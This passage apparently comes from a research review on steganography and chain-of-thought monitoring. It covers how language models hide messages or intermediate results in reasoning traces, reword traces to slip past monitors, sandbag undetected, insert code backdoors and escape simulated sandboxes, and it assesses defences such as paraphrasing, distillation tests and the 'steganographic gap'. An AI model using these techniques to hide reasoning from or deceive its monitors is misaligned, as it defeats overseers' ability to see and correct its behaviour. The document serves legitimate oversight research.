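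Steganographic messaging and steganographic reasoning have less in common with authorship obfuscation, because the model has to preserve a signal, whereas an obfuscator only has to remove one. Suppose a text contains 14 choices between "begin" and "start". An author hiding their identity can use any of the roughly 1,000 sequences that contain the two words in about the usual proportions. A model that wants to encode a particular three-digit number in those choices, while keeping the same proportions, has only about one sequence available. An author who leaves one identifying word in place may still escape identification, but a model that gets one word wrong may read back the wrong number and get the rest of its calculation wrong.

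Some of the best disguises also won't work for hidden content, because the content has to remain readable. An author can have another program rewrite the text without knowing exactly what it changed. The same kind of rewriting would probably destroy content hidden in a model's trace, just as nearly all of the synonym messages were lost in the StegoGuard-LM experiment. The drop from 0.94 to 0.50 in Shokri and colleagues' study therefore shows how well a language model can remove a style, but not how well a model can preserve a hidden message.

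Hiding a short number in a reasoning trace is in one respect easier than disguising authorship. An author's habits affect the use of hundreds of common words, including many the author never thinks about, and a good disguise has to change a large share of them. A model that hides one short number can leave nearly all of its normal style unchanged. An attribution system would correctly identify the model as the author, but this would reveal nothing about the hidden number.

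Authorship investigators and AI overseers also have different evidence. Brennan and colleagues had thousands of words of undisguised prose from every candidate, and the case against MacMaster relied on posts under his own name. An overseer may have no traces known to be free of hidden content. But a developer can run a model on the same problem a thousand times and record the probability of every token, which nobody can do with a human author. These runs show precisely how the model normally writes, but they don't help if the model hides something in every run.

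Detectors of obfuscated text don't transfer well to reasoning traces either. The smoothness test works because an obfuscation program makes a person's finished text less smooth. A model that hides content as it writes can choose words that fit the context from the start, because it isn't altering a finished text.

Zhai and colleagues' method of training on known disguises could in principle work for traces. They could produce as many obfuscated posts as they liked because they had the programs that authors might use. A developer, however, doesn't have the encoding that a model may have invented during training. The developer could train other models to hide information and use their traces as examples, but a detector trained on those might be no better prepared for the real encoding than the Mutant-X system was for simplified posts.

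A model in training may get much more feedback than a human author. If developers reward a model for traces that a monitor doesn't flag, the monitor serves the same function as the classifier in Mutant-X's search. Skaf and colleagues' models learned to avoid forbidden strings in this way. Mutant-X did much worse against classifiers that weren't used in its search, so a detector that developers keep out of training would probably remain more useful than one that shaped the model's rewards. Keeping a detector secret would offer limited protection, though, because the volunteers on Mechanical Turk fooled systems they had never practised against.

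## Reworded reasoning and the use of paraphrase

A model can sometimes get past a monitor by rewording its reasoning, without using any code. It may learn to do this if developers penalise it for what its traces contain. Overseers can also paraphrase traces, which tends to destroy any code that depends on the original wording.

### Training against visible bad intent

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works. A model that earns reward for passing them can cheat by skipping them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues penalised a model when its trace showed that it intended to cheat this way. According to Skaf and colleagues' summary, the reasoning about misbehaviour disappeared from the traces, but the misbehaviour continued.

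The model may have reworded its intention, or it may have stopped writing it down. Skaf and colleagues point out that nobody had shown that these traces still carried the hidden reasoning. Skipping a test takes little planning, so a model could plausibly decide to skip one without writing anything about it.

A program that compared traces from before and after the penalty would detect that phrases about skipping tests had become rare. But they would also become rare if the model had stopped cheating, so the overseer would have to check whether the tests still ran. A trace that leads to skipped tests might also be shorter or vaguer than one that leads to working code. An overseer could measure that difference, although many honest traces are short or vague too.

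Skaf and colleagues' own experiments are more informative because the replacement words are visible. They rewarded a small model for correct answers and penalized it whenever its trace contained a forbidden string. After the model replaced the asterisk with "times", they also banned "times", "by" and several related strings. The model switched to "\cdot", a typesetting command for a multiplication dot. They then banned about 70 synonyms, and the model used a Unicode character that looks almost identical to an asterisk but has a different code number.

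The model could also replace words that had never been penalised. In a task about what other people believe, Skaf and colleagues penalised the names of the characters that appeared in training. The model learned to replace those names with other labels, and then did the same with new names in the test questions. A developer who bans a list of words may therefore teach a model to avoid the whole category those words belong to.

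Simple counts would find most of these replacements. A program that counts characters would immediately find the lookalike asterisk, which is almost invisible to a human reader but rare in ordinary text. The letters R and L, which replaced "heads" and "tails" in the coin-flip task, would also stand out. Suppose an earlier checkpoint used such a letter in place of the word once in 1,000 times, and the new model always does. If the choices are independent, the new model is $1{,}000^8 = 10^{24}$ times as likely as the earlier checkpoint to produce a trace with eight of these letters.

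The word "times" is harder to judge. Its frequency would rise between checkpoints, but people often use it for multiplication, so someone would still have to read the traces to find out why it rose, as with o3's "scoreboard".

These replacements are easy to find partly because the models only had to avoid a list of strings. A model trained against a monitor that understands language would have to find phrasing that sounds harmless. For example, a model that planned to corrupt another model's training data could describe its work as checking the quality of that data. Its notes on how the data could go wrong would look much the same whether they were meant to prevent the problem or cause it. If an honest model would have written the same sentences, no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two models.

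### Does rewriting leave a mark?

Rewording might still leave some general trace in a text's style. The closest evidence comes from research on people who use language models to edit their own writing.

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared about 45,000 texts by people and by eight language models. The texts came from five sources, including Wikipedia, scientific abstracts and Reddit stories. They measured 14 stylistic features and trained simple classifiers to separate human from AI writing. Accuracy was above 90% on all sources together, on each source separately, and for every model except GPT-OSS-120B, where it was about 79%.

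Lexical diversity and entropy were the most useful features for telling AI texts from human ones. Lexical diversity was about two standard deviations higher in the AI texts. Entropy, which here measures how evenly a text uses the words in its vocabulary, was about one standard deviation higher. Lexical diversity was among the five most useful features in 13 of 14 comparisons, and entropy in 12. The other features were much less consistent across sources and models.

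Shan and colleagues then had three of the models edit 1,000 human texts, using 31 instructions that ranged from correcting grammar to paraphrasing, which produced 273,420 edited texts. Editing raised lexical diversity only slightly and lowered entropy, whereas texts written entirely by AI had more of both. A detector that treats high entropy as a sign of AI writing would therefore tend to rate an edited text as more human than the original. Lexical density, the share of words that carry content, had contributed little to recognising AI writing, but a change in it was the clearest sign of editing.

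The 14 features were good at separating edited texts from fully AI-written ones, but much worse at separating edited texts from human ones. Neural networks trained to recognise editing did better at the second task, and combining the two methods worked best. How easy an edit was to detect also depended on the kind of edit, how much of the text it changed and which model made it.

Some scientific conferences let reviewers use a language model to polish a review but not to write it. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) studied this distinction in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They built a collection of 50,156 reviews, including human reviews from 2017 or earlier, versions of these that a model had polished, and reviews that a model had written from scratch. They tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, and three open-source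 ones, of which Fast-DetectGPT did best.

| Detector | Fully AI-written reviews detected | Polished human reviews labelled AI | Unpolished human reviews labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98.3% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 95.8% | 3.4% | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 70% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

Even an error rate of 3% would mean 2,250 false accusations at a conference with 75,000 reviews, all polished within the rules. The figures for human reviews may also overstate the commercial detectors' accuracy, because the detectors may have been trained on these old reviews. Saha and colleagues also trained their own classifiers on stylometric features of peer reviews, but these failed on reviews by models not in the training data.

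Paraphrasing did not always hide the AI's involvement. When Saha and colleagues paraphrased fully AI-written reviews to evade detection, Pangram still labelled 92.8% of them as AI or mixed. The detectors labelled polished human reviews as AI more often after they were paraphrased.

In both studies, the detector has an advantage it wouldn't have with reasoning traces. When a language model edits a person's text, it adds some of its own style to the person's. When a model rewords its own reasoning, there is only one style, and the model usually isn't altering a finished text as an obfuscation program does. A general detector of rewording in traces therefore seems unlikely to work well, though neither study tested one.

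### Paraphrase as a defence

An overseer can have another model rewrite a trace before anyone uses it. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) tested this defence in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, using models that are now several generations old.

Roger and Greenblatt first showed that a hidden intermediate result could help a model. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo political questions and trained it to give whichever answer the user would agree with. The user revealed their politics only indirectly, for example by saying they had liked the president elected when they were a certain age. The model could rarely work out the user's politics when it had to answer immediately, so they trained it to begin with one of 18 stock sentences, each of which stood for an election year. For example, "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" stood for 1972.

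With this code, the model's answers matched the user's views 80% of the time, compared with 54% without any intermediate step. Choosing the opening sentence at random gave no benefit, so the improvement came from the hidden year. In two of the six training runs, the model did not learn to use the code accurately.

The defence has a weaker, trusted model rewrite each part of the trace, and the stronger model has to continue from the new version. An opening sentence that stands for 1972 might be reworded into one that stands for another year or for nothing. The paraphraser has to be too weak to understand the code, because otherwise it might preserve the hidden content.

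Models at the time were bad at hiding information, so Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs to do it for them. Some of these programs hid messages in invented acronyms, a stated age or the choice of opening sentence. Others slightly shifted the probabilities of the next token. In most tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo then paraphrased answers by GPT-4, and a decoder tried to recover the message. In nearly all cases, fewer than 2 bits per answer got through, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

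That average can be low even if a whole message occasionally gets through. By Roger and Greenblatt's formula, a 30-bit message that arrives intact once in 20 attempts, and is otherwise lost completely, counts as only about 1.2 bits. Each success would still deliver all 30 bits, enough to encode three three-digit door codes.

Traces have also become much longer. A trace of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, so at 3 bits per kilobyte it could carry about 120 bits, or twelve door codes. That would be plenty for a short message to an accomplice but much less useful for hidden reasoning, because the model could pass along only one three-digit result for about every 3 kilobytes of text.

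Paraphrasing hardly affected the quality of answers to mathematics questions but lowered the score on a broader set of instructions by 8%. Some content is also hard to rewrite. If a program contains a large prime number, a weak paraphraser may flag the number as possibly hiding something but be unable to produce another one that works. It may also be unable to determine whether two commands can be safely swapped. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising text that is unnecessarily hard to paraphrase, such as an obscure example where a standard one would do.

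They also warned that if the best models became much more capable than the best model too weak to help hide content, the paraphraser could either lose more of the useful reasoning or have to be a model that the overseer doesn't trust.

Paraphrasing also destroyed nearly all the synonym messages in the StegoGuard-LM experiment, but it doesn't work against reworded reasoning. A paraphraser might turn "It would be tidier to clear out the older files" into "Removing the old files first would keep things neat", which hides the destruction of evidence just as well.

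### The distillation test

An overseer can also test whether a model relies on a code by paraphrasing its trace while the model is still working and checking whether its answers get worse. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, tried a rough version of this on a Claude model and found that the interruptions themselves were a problem. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, reduced its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7%, so a drop after paraphrasing would not have shown that the model used a code.

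Roger's solution was to compare two new models that learn from the traces. Training one model to imitate another's text is called distillation. The test had four steps:

1. Collect 10,000 traces in which an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, had solved a mathematics problem correctly.
2. Have the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them, with instructions to standardise the format.
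3. Train one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original traces and another copy on the paraphrases.
4. Compare how often the two copies solve mathematics problems.

Suppose the original model stores an intermediate result by choosing between a bulleted and a numbered list. The first copy can learn this code from the original traces. The paraphrases mix up the two kinds of list, so the second copy can't learn the code from them and should solve fewer problems.

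The two copies performed almost equally well, which suggests that hidden content in the wording or layout played no significant part in solving these problems. Paraphrasing the traces in separate chunks made their style less consistent and gave slightly worse results. Roger also repeated the test with weaker base models, which solved far fewer problems, but those that learned from paraphrases again did about as well as those that learned from originals.

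For comparison, Roger also trained one model to answer with an empty trace and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly, which showed that the content of the reasoning mattered, not just the extra computation it allowed.

In a reply to comments, Roger estimated how much hidden reasoning the test could have missed. If paraphrasing broke at least a fifth of the code, the code's total contribution could be at most five times the accuracy gap between the two copies. That put the upper bound at about 7 percentage points. Writing a trace improved accuracy by more than 50 points, so most of the benefit seemed to come from reasoning anyone could read. Roger would have been very concerned by a gap of about 5 points, since five times that is about half the benefit.

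The bound is uncertain because it implies a gap of about 1.4 points, and Roger put the standard error of each accuracy figure at about 1 point. If the errors were independent, the true gap could be around 4 points and the bound around 20. The uncertainty is probably smaller because all the models answered the same questions. Roger also notes that a small amount of visible reasoning might account for most of the benefit, which would make the comparison with 50 points less reassuring.

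### What the result can mean

Anwar and colleagues say that Anthropic later used this test to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6. They argue that the test's results are hard to interpret, whether or not it finds a gap.

If there is no gap, the paraphrase may have preserved the code. A paraphraser that turned every numbered list into a bulleted one, and vice versa, would change the layout without losing any information, and the second copy would learn the code in reverse. Roger agreed that this could happen but thought it unlikely to explain the result, because the paraphraser had standardised some features and varied others at random. One commenter worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might share its successor's code, which Roger would have found very surprising.

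The first copy may also have failed to learn the code from the original traces. It would then have no advantage over the second copy, even if the model that wrote the traces relied heavily on the code. A developer can check for this by comparing the first copy with that model. In the Claude experiment, the difference between the two was small, so the copy can't have missed much that mattered for these problems.

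A gap would also be ambiguous, because the paraphraser may have removed useful steps along with the hidden content, or produced a style that the base model found harder to learn. Roger tried to avoid the second problem by asking for plain English and common formatting. Damaged text can also make the result hard to interpret. In one experiment, deleting a random 20% of the words greatly reduced performance, by about the same amount for originals and paraphrases, so the drop probably had nothing to do with a code.

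Anwar and colleagues tested the paraphrasing step on codes they had planted themselves. They trained a model to summarise loan applications in a way that secretly showed the applicant's nationality, and to accept or reject applicants based on the summaries. The six codes covered layout, wording and meaning. One, for example, used capital letters in the headings for English applicants and lower case for Welsh ones.

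A mild paraphraser failed to remove five of the six codes. A more aggressive one weakened the codes, but it also damaged information relevant to the loan decision in 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the code. The distillation test could therefore miss a real code with the mild paraphraser, or report a gap when there was no code with the aggressive one. Anwar and colleagues have also trained a paraphraser to make hidden content readable to a monitor, which avoids the choice between these two errors.

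The paraphrasing step can work when the code is simple. Liu and colleagues trained a model to encode its reasoning and measured what they call its paraphrasability. The score was consistently negative, even when they changed the paraphrasing model and how it rewrote the text. However, they knew in advance that the model used a code, which an overseer usually doesn't know.

Content carried by meaning or by the pattern of reasoning can survive a rewording that preserves meaning, as *Conceptual Steganography* demonstrates.

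The choice of tasks also limits the distillation test. Roger chose mathematics because traces help a great deal there and because companies do a lot of reinforcement learning on it, which gives a code more opportunity to develop. One commenter doubted that a model had any reason to hide its reasoning about mathematics, except perhaps to save space. Roger agreed that a model trained against a strong monitor of its traces would have been a more interesting subject. The test also averages over thousands of traces, so it would probably miss a code that a model used only rarely, when it had something to hide.

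## What current models can hide in their reasoning

Schulz and colleagues report that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model, and they suggest three possible reasons. Current training may give models little incentive to hide their reasoning, models may have too little control over what they write in their traces, or hiding reasoning may be hard to learn even with an incentive. To test whether hiding is hard, researchers have told or trained models to hide things and measured how well they do it.

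### Hidden messages and hidden calculations

Schulz and colleagues gave each model an ordinary request and a hidden task of tracking a changing value, such as a running total or the position of the ball in the shell game. The model had to answer the request and use the form of its answer to record each new value. One variant, the messaging version, supplied the values in the prompt. The encoded version made the model work them out, but dropped the ordinary request and allowed an obvious code.

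A prompt with worked examples was the weakest method of eliciting these behaviours. Several leading models could hide supplied values accurately without making the monitor suspicious. When they also had to calculate the values, they were either accurate or inconspicuous, but almost never both. Only GPT-5.5 did better at the shell game with encoded reasoning than with no written steps.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps. Its accuracy at steganographic reasoning was still only 69% after 760 steps.

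Fine-tuning, which here means training a model to imitate correct examples, worked better. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to encode 95% of the values correctly.

| Model | Running total, messaging | Running total, steganographic reasoning | Shell game, messaging | Shell game, steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 |
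| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 | – | – |

When models learned steganographic reasoning, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they did for messaging. Encoded reasoning never took more than 200 steps. Two of the failures to learn steganographic reasoning are weak evidence that the models can't learn it, because Schulz and colleagues stopped Inkling's run and Qwen's shell game run after only twice as many steps as messaging had needed.

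### Calculating silently, then writing it down

Models hid nearly all ten values correctly, from the first to the last, when the prompt supplied them. When the unsuccessful models had to calculate the values, they got the first few right and did no better than guessing on the rest.

Schulz and colleagues conclude that the models worked out the first few values silently, within their layers, before writing them down. This is messaging, even though the values came from a calculation. A model that reasoned through its text would read each value back to find the next, so it could continue well past the point where silent calculation fails. The Qwen model's 69% fits this explanation, because it had to hide five on-or-off values, and a model that knew the first two and guessed the other three would average 70%.

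The models' final answers support the same conclusion. If hidden values serve as working memory, writing them should give a model better final answers than writing no steps. In the prompting experiments with the shell game, steganographic reasoning did not improve any model's answers.

Schulz and colleagues suspect that models struggle to carry out a hidden calculation because they have to do every step at once. In a single pass through its layers, the model has to read the last hidden value, update it, encode the result and continue an answer about something else. Models can hide content or calculate separately, but doing both together may require internal mechanisms that they don't develop by learning either skill alone. The experiments did not test this.

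### A convenient cover task

Steganographic reasoning was much easier with one cover task, in which the model had to fill a knapsack with items of different weights, try several combinations and report the best. It hardly matters which combinations a model tries along the way, so these choices can carry hidden values without making the answer worse.

With only a prompt, GPT-5.5 correctly encoded all 24 values of an on-or-off switch on this task. Its final answers were right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it wrote no steps (guessing would give 50%). The eight other models failed. With reinforcement learning, the Qwen model that had stalled at 69% reached 100% on sequences of nine values within about 20 training steps.

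That training rewarded each correctly hidden value, which a developer would have no reason to do. Schulz and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a reward only for the final answer. The small Qwen model learned nothing, but by step 30 Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is about ten times as large, gave perfect final answers and had started to hide the intermediate values correctly. The prompt had described the encoding, so the model didn't have to invent one, but it learned without any direct reward that using the encoding helped.

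Schulz and colleagues tested whether models used their hidden values by changing one value partway through and letting the model continue. Beyond the first three or four positions, no successful model returned to the correct sequence. The models trained on the knapsack task by reinforcement learning carried the error forward, as expected if they were reading the values back.

Agents make many similarly arbitrary choices, such as what to name the variables in a program, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors watch these closely. A statistical test could help if a model normally follows strong patterns, such as always trying the heaviest items first, but if its normal choices vary at random, the coded ones may look the same.

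These experiments made steganographic reasoning easier to learn than it would be in practice, because the models had explicit instructions, simple hidden tasks and frequent rewards. However, Schulz and colleagues could test the leading models only with prompts, and in each setting only the more capable model learned to reason this way. An AI company that applied reinforcement learning to its best model might get a very different result.

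### Two other sets of experiments

Karpov also tested hiding and calculating separately. In one experiment, 34 models had to hide a regular sequence of numbers, such as 12, 15, 18 and 21, while answering an unrelated question. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. It hid sequences totalling four digits without a mistake in 54% of attempts, and it hid eight single-digit numbers without a mistake every time. No model ever hid a sequence of 16 or more digits without a mistake.

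Newer Claude Opus models were better at this, with average accuracy rising from 43% for Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5. Some newer GPT models scored lower, but they often refused the task, so their scores may understate their ability.

In the other experiment, five models had to solve arithmetic problems, equations or mazes covertly. Karpov counted a success only if the hidden answer was right and the monitor detected nothing. The same model also had to fail the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 full stops as filler. No combination of model and problem type had a success rate above 11%, and most had a rate of zero.

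After writing full stops, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every problem that it solved covertly, plus 128 more. Many of these problems therefore didn't require written working memory, even though Karpov had selected ones that the models could solve with a trace but not immediately.

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2025) also found that leading models can hide messages, according to Schulz and colleagues. Its best result for steganographic reasoning was a small improvement in accuracy when a model tracked an on-or-off variable through a few updates. Schulz and colleagues tried to replicate this improvement and concluded that it probably didn't come from steganographic reasoning.

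All three teams found that models can hide short messages but usually can't carry out a long calculation in hidden form. The knapsack task is the only clear exception among prompted models. Because the teams used different models, hidden tasks and carriers, a badly chosen encoding is less likely to explain the failures.

These experiments involved ordinary answers. To hide something in an actual trace, a model also has to control what it writes there.

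### Control over the trace

In March 2026, models had little control over how they wrote their reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. The leading models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces. In one example from the related paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, a model must reason about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like this only 5% of the time.

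The models generally understood what to do. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, and telling a model that someone was monitoring it increased control slightly. Control declined as models reasoned for longer.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had far more control over its reasoning trace. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by AISI in which Astra followed an instruction about its trace in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The news site Forkast gives lower figures of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol, probably from a different test.

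AISI's December report, as 凤凰网 describes it, found that recent models in general are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI measured only what models do when instructed, so the results don't show how often models leave things out on their own initiative.

Training methods may explain part of the change. In November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase a model's control over its traces. In March, it had found that a small open model's control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore probably depends on what the training rewards and which model is trained.

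### What a model can do with this control

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could use its control to deceive a monitor. It told Astra and Sol to do badly on purpose on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor then read the traces from questions the models had answered correctly without this instruction but now got wrong.

When the models were also told to avoid detection, the monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes but nearly all of Sol's. It caught none of Astra's on programming tasks. When Astra was told that a monitor was reading the trace but not told to evade it, Astra didn't try to hide what it was doing.

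In another test, which required much longer reasoning, Astra had to secretly solve a mathematics problem while working on a programming task, and hide the answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of visible reasoning. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that read both its trace and its actions always detected the hidden work. Sol almost never solved some problems that it could usually solve without the programming task.

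OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning. This agrees with the experiments by Schulz and Karpov but isn't conclusive. The monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, whereas a monitor in ordinary use has to watch for many kinds of misbehaviour. A model that can underperform undetected could also do so on a test of its ability to hide things, though OpenAI reports no sign that Astra did this.

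AISI found no general breakdown in legibility either. It could usually understand Astra's reasoning, although Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models and used more phrases with unclear meanings. AISI expected some of them to make sense with more context. A detector based on older models' traces might well flag many of these phrases, as it would flag o3's odd words.

### Reasoning without writing anything

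A model can also keep its reasoning out of the trace by doing it within its layers. AISI measures this ability with math competition problems. A model's limit is the difficulty level at which it solves 50% of problems, expressed as the time a strong student would need to solve one.

In the September system card, Astra's limit was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate its score. The December figures were about 40 minutes for Astra and 6 for the best earlier model. These times are rough estimates of difficulty, but even the lowest figure for Astra is about five times the highest for the earlier models.

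Better prediction of text seems to be one cause, as OpenAI found. The pseudonymous writer draganover (2026) collects more evidence for this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks all the leading AI companies to publish how perplexity relates to silent reasoning in their models. If the relationship holds, making better models will probably keep improving silent reasoning, even without any training that encourages hiding.

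The network's design can also help a model reason silently. Forkast reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which sends information through some of the same layers several times before the model writes the next token. Results can therefore return to lower layers without passing through the text, and the model can take more serial steps between tokens. If the number of repetitions is limited, a long enough calculation still has to pass through the trace, but the limit may be high. OpenAI found that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning. It expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent, although it regards silent reasoning and control over traces as imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor.

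### Nothing in the text to detect

Text statistics can't detect silent reasoning that leaves the wording of the trace unchanged. Suppose a model silently decides to sabotage a program with a subtle bug, then writes the same trace that an honest model might write before making that mistake by accident. If it chooses its words with the same probabilities as the honest model, the KL divergence between the two kinds of trace is zero, and by Cachin's bound every detector flags both equally often. A better detector of hidden writing wouldn't help, because the trace contains no hidden message.

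A silent decision could still change the text indirectly. 凤凰网 mentions an OpenAI finding that agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know a monitor is watching. An overseer could easily measure this drop in length, but could not recover the missing reasoning from it.

How much this matters depends on how much reasoning a dangerous plan needs. Deciding to answer a question wrongly takes very little, but planning a long attack on a computer system might take far more than a model can do silently, and models are still poor at hiding that much reasoning in their text. Text statistics remain useful for catching a short message to an accomplice, or intermediate results that a model hides in arbitrary choices. As models get better at silent reasoning, they will need to write down fewer intermediate results, so there will be fewer for a detector to find.

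When the trace contains no evidence, an overseer can still watch what the model does. AISI tested a monitor that saw only the actions of models trying to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted environments meant to contain them. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, but it still refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

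## Tests that compare behaviour instead of wording

A hidden message is useful only if some reader can act on it. An overseer can therefore look for hidden content by comparing how much a trace helps different readers, even if its wording looks normal. Anwar and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called the steganographic gap, partly to avoid the circular search for clean reference traces.

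### How the steganographic gap works

The test involves a suspect model, which wrote the traces, and a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any code the suspect may use. The overseer picks a set of questions with known answers and then takes five steps:

1. Ask the suspect model the questions without showing it the traces.
2. Ask it again with the traces. The improvement in its score is the suspect's gain.
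3. Ask the trusted model the same questions without the traces.
4. Ask the trusted model again with the traces. The improvement is the trusted model's gain.
5. Subtract the trusted model's gain from the suspect's gain.

Both models have to answer immediately. Otherwise they could work out the answers afresh, and their scores would reveal little about the traces.

If $G_s$ is the suspect's gain and $G_t$ is the trusted model's gain, the gap and its normalised version are

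$$\Delta=G_s-G_t\qquad\qquad\tilde\Delta=1-\frac{G_t}{G_s}$$

Suppose both models answer 40% of the questions correctly without the traces. With the traces, the suspect reaches 90% and the trusted model 50%. The gains are 50 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 40 points and the normalised gap is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. The trusted model misses 80% of the benefit the suspect gets from the traces. If the trusted model also reached 90% with the traces, both gaps would be zero.

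The normalised gap is easier to compare across tasks, but it becomes unreliable when the suspect gains little. If the gains are 2 points and 1 point, the normalised gap is 0.5, although a difference of 1 point could easily be due to chance.

### Why it can expose a perfectly hidden message

Suppose an agent hides a three-digit door code in travel notes, using a method that gives the notes, over all possible codes, the same distribution as ordinary travel notes. By Cachin's bound, any detector that sees only the text flags both kinds of notes equally often. But a reader with the key can still recover the code. If the overseer asks both the suspect model and a trusted model for the code, the suspect might be right every time, while the trusted model can only guess and is right once in 1,000 attempts on average. Their accuracy then differs by 99.9 percentage points, even though the KL divergence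 between the two kinds of notes is zero.

Message length matters less for these tests than for text statistics. A single hidden bit is very hard to detect by counting words, but if it tells an accomplice which of two servers to attack, it raises the accomplice's chance of picking the right one from 50% to 100%. A long hidden message produces no gap if it has nothing to do with the overseer's questions. Anwar and colleagues consider this an advantage because the test responds most strongly to hidden content that affects decisions.

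To run these tests, the overseer needs access to a reader that can decode the message. That reader is the suspect model itself when it writes to itself, or another AI agent when it writes to that agent. If the recipient is a person outside the company, the overseer may have no one to test, unless the model that wrote the message can also read it.

### What the experiments found

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure mainly on codes they had planted themselves. In one experiment, they trained three versions of a model to track coin flips. One learned only to solve the task. Another learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third also learned a second word for each, "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

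| Suspect model | Trusted model | Suspect's gain | Trusted model's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four code words | No code words | 52 points | About 4 points | 0.92 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |
| Four code words | Four code words | 52 points | About 52 points | About 0 |
| Two code words | No code words | 50 points | About 15 points | 0.70 |

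The gap was 0.29 in one case and 0.70 in another, although the trusted model lacked two of the suspect's code words in both. Perhaps a model that already reads "Sun" as heads can use it to infer the meaning of "East" from context, while a model that knows no code words has no such clue. Anwar and colleagues conclude that an overseer has to measure how well a trusted model reads the traces rather than infer it from the number of code words the model knows.

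Another experiment used Rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The suspect model saw its original traces, and the trusted model saw copies with a varying share of the words encoded. When the same model played both roles, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words encoded to 1 with all words encoded. With a smaller trusted model, the gap was negative when few words were encoded, because the smaller model had solved fewer problems by itself and so gained more from a readable trace.

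A third experiment came closer to a real threat. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its traces in a cipher that substitutes pairs of letters. The model had to solve a programming problem and insert a backdoor, a hidden function that a secret input would activate. The overseer had to identify that input. The gap grew as the number of enciphered training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000, whichever trusted model the researchers used.

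Trusted models based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5. GPT-4.1 may decode a related model's cipher more easily, or stricter safeguards may have limited GPT-5's performance. A more capable trusted model is therefore not always the better choice. A trusted model closely related to the suspect might even be able to interpret its code, and the gap would then not reveal it.

### A code that any capable model can read

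The measure should stay at zero when the trusted model can read the hidden content too. Anwar and colleagues checked this with their loan-application task, in which a model makes decisions from its own summaries. In the training data, the bank always rejected English applicants and accepted Welsh ones. The model lost reward for mentioning nationality, but it learned to describe English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh applicants in a positive one. Its decisions matched the bank's about 90% of the time, while a rule based on income and expenses would have matched only 70%.

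An untrained copy of the model served as the trusted reader. With the summaries, both models predicted the loan decision with 88% accuracy, because any capable model can tell that a summary is unfavourable. The untrained copy gained about twice as much from them as the trained model did. The normalised gap was −1, so there was no sign of a private code.

Neither model could name the applicant's nationality from the summary, even though the trained model had taken the nationality into account when writing it. A model can therefore write a signal that it cannot explain when asked. This weakens the test when the overseer relies on the model that wrote the text to interpret it.

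According to Anwar and colleagues, the model in an earlier version of this experiment, by Farquhar and colleagues, also started with tone but switched to a private code after much more training. An untrained copy couldn't read that code, so a gap of zero early in training may not last.

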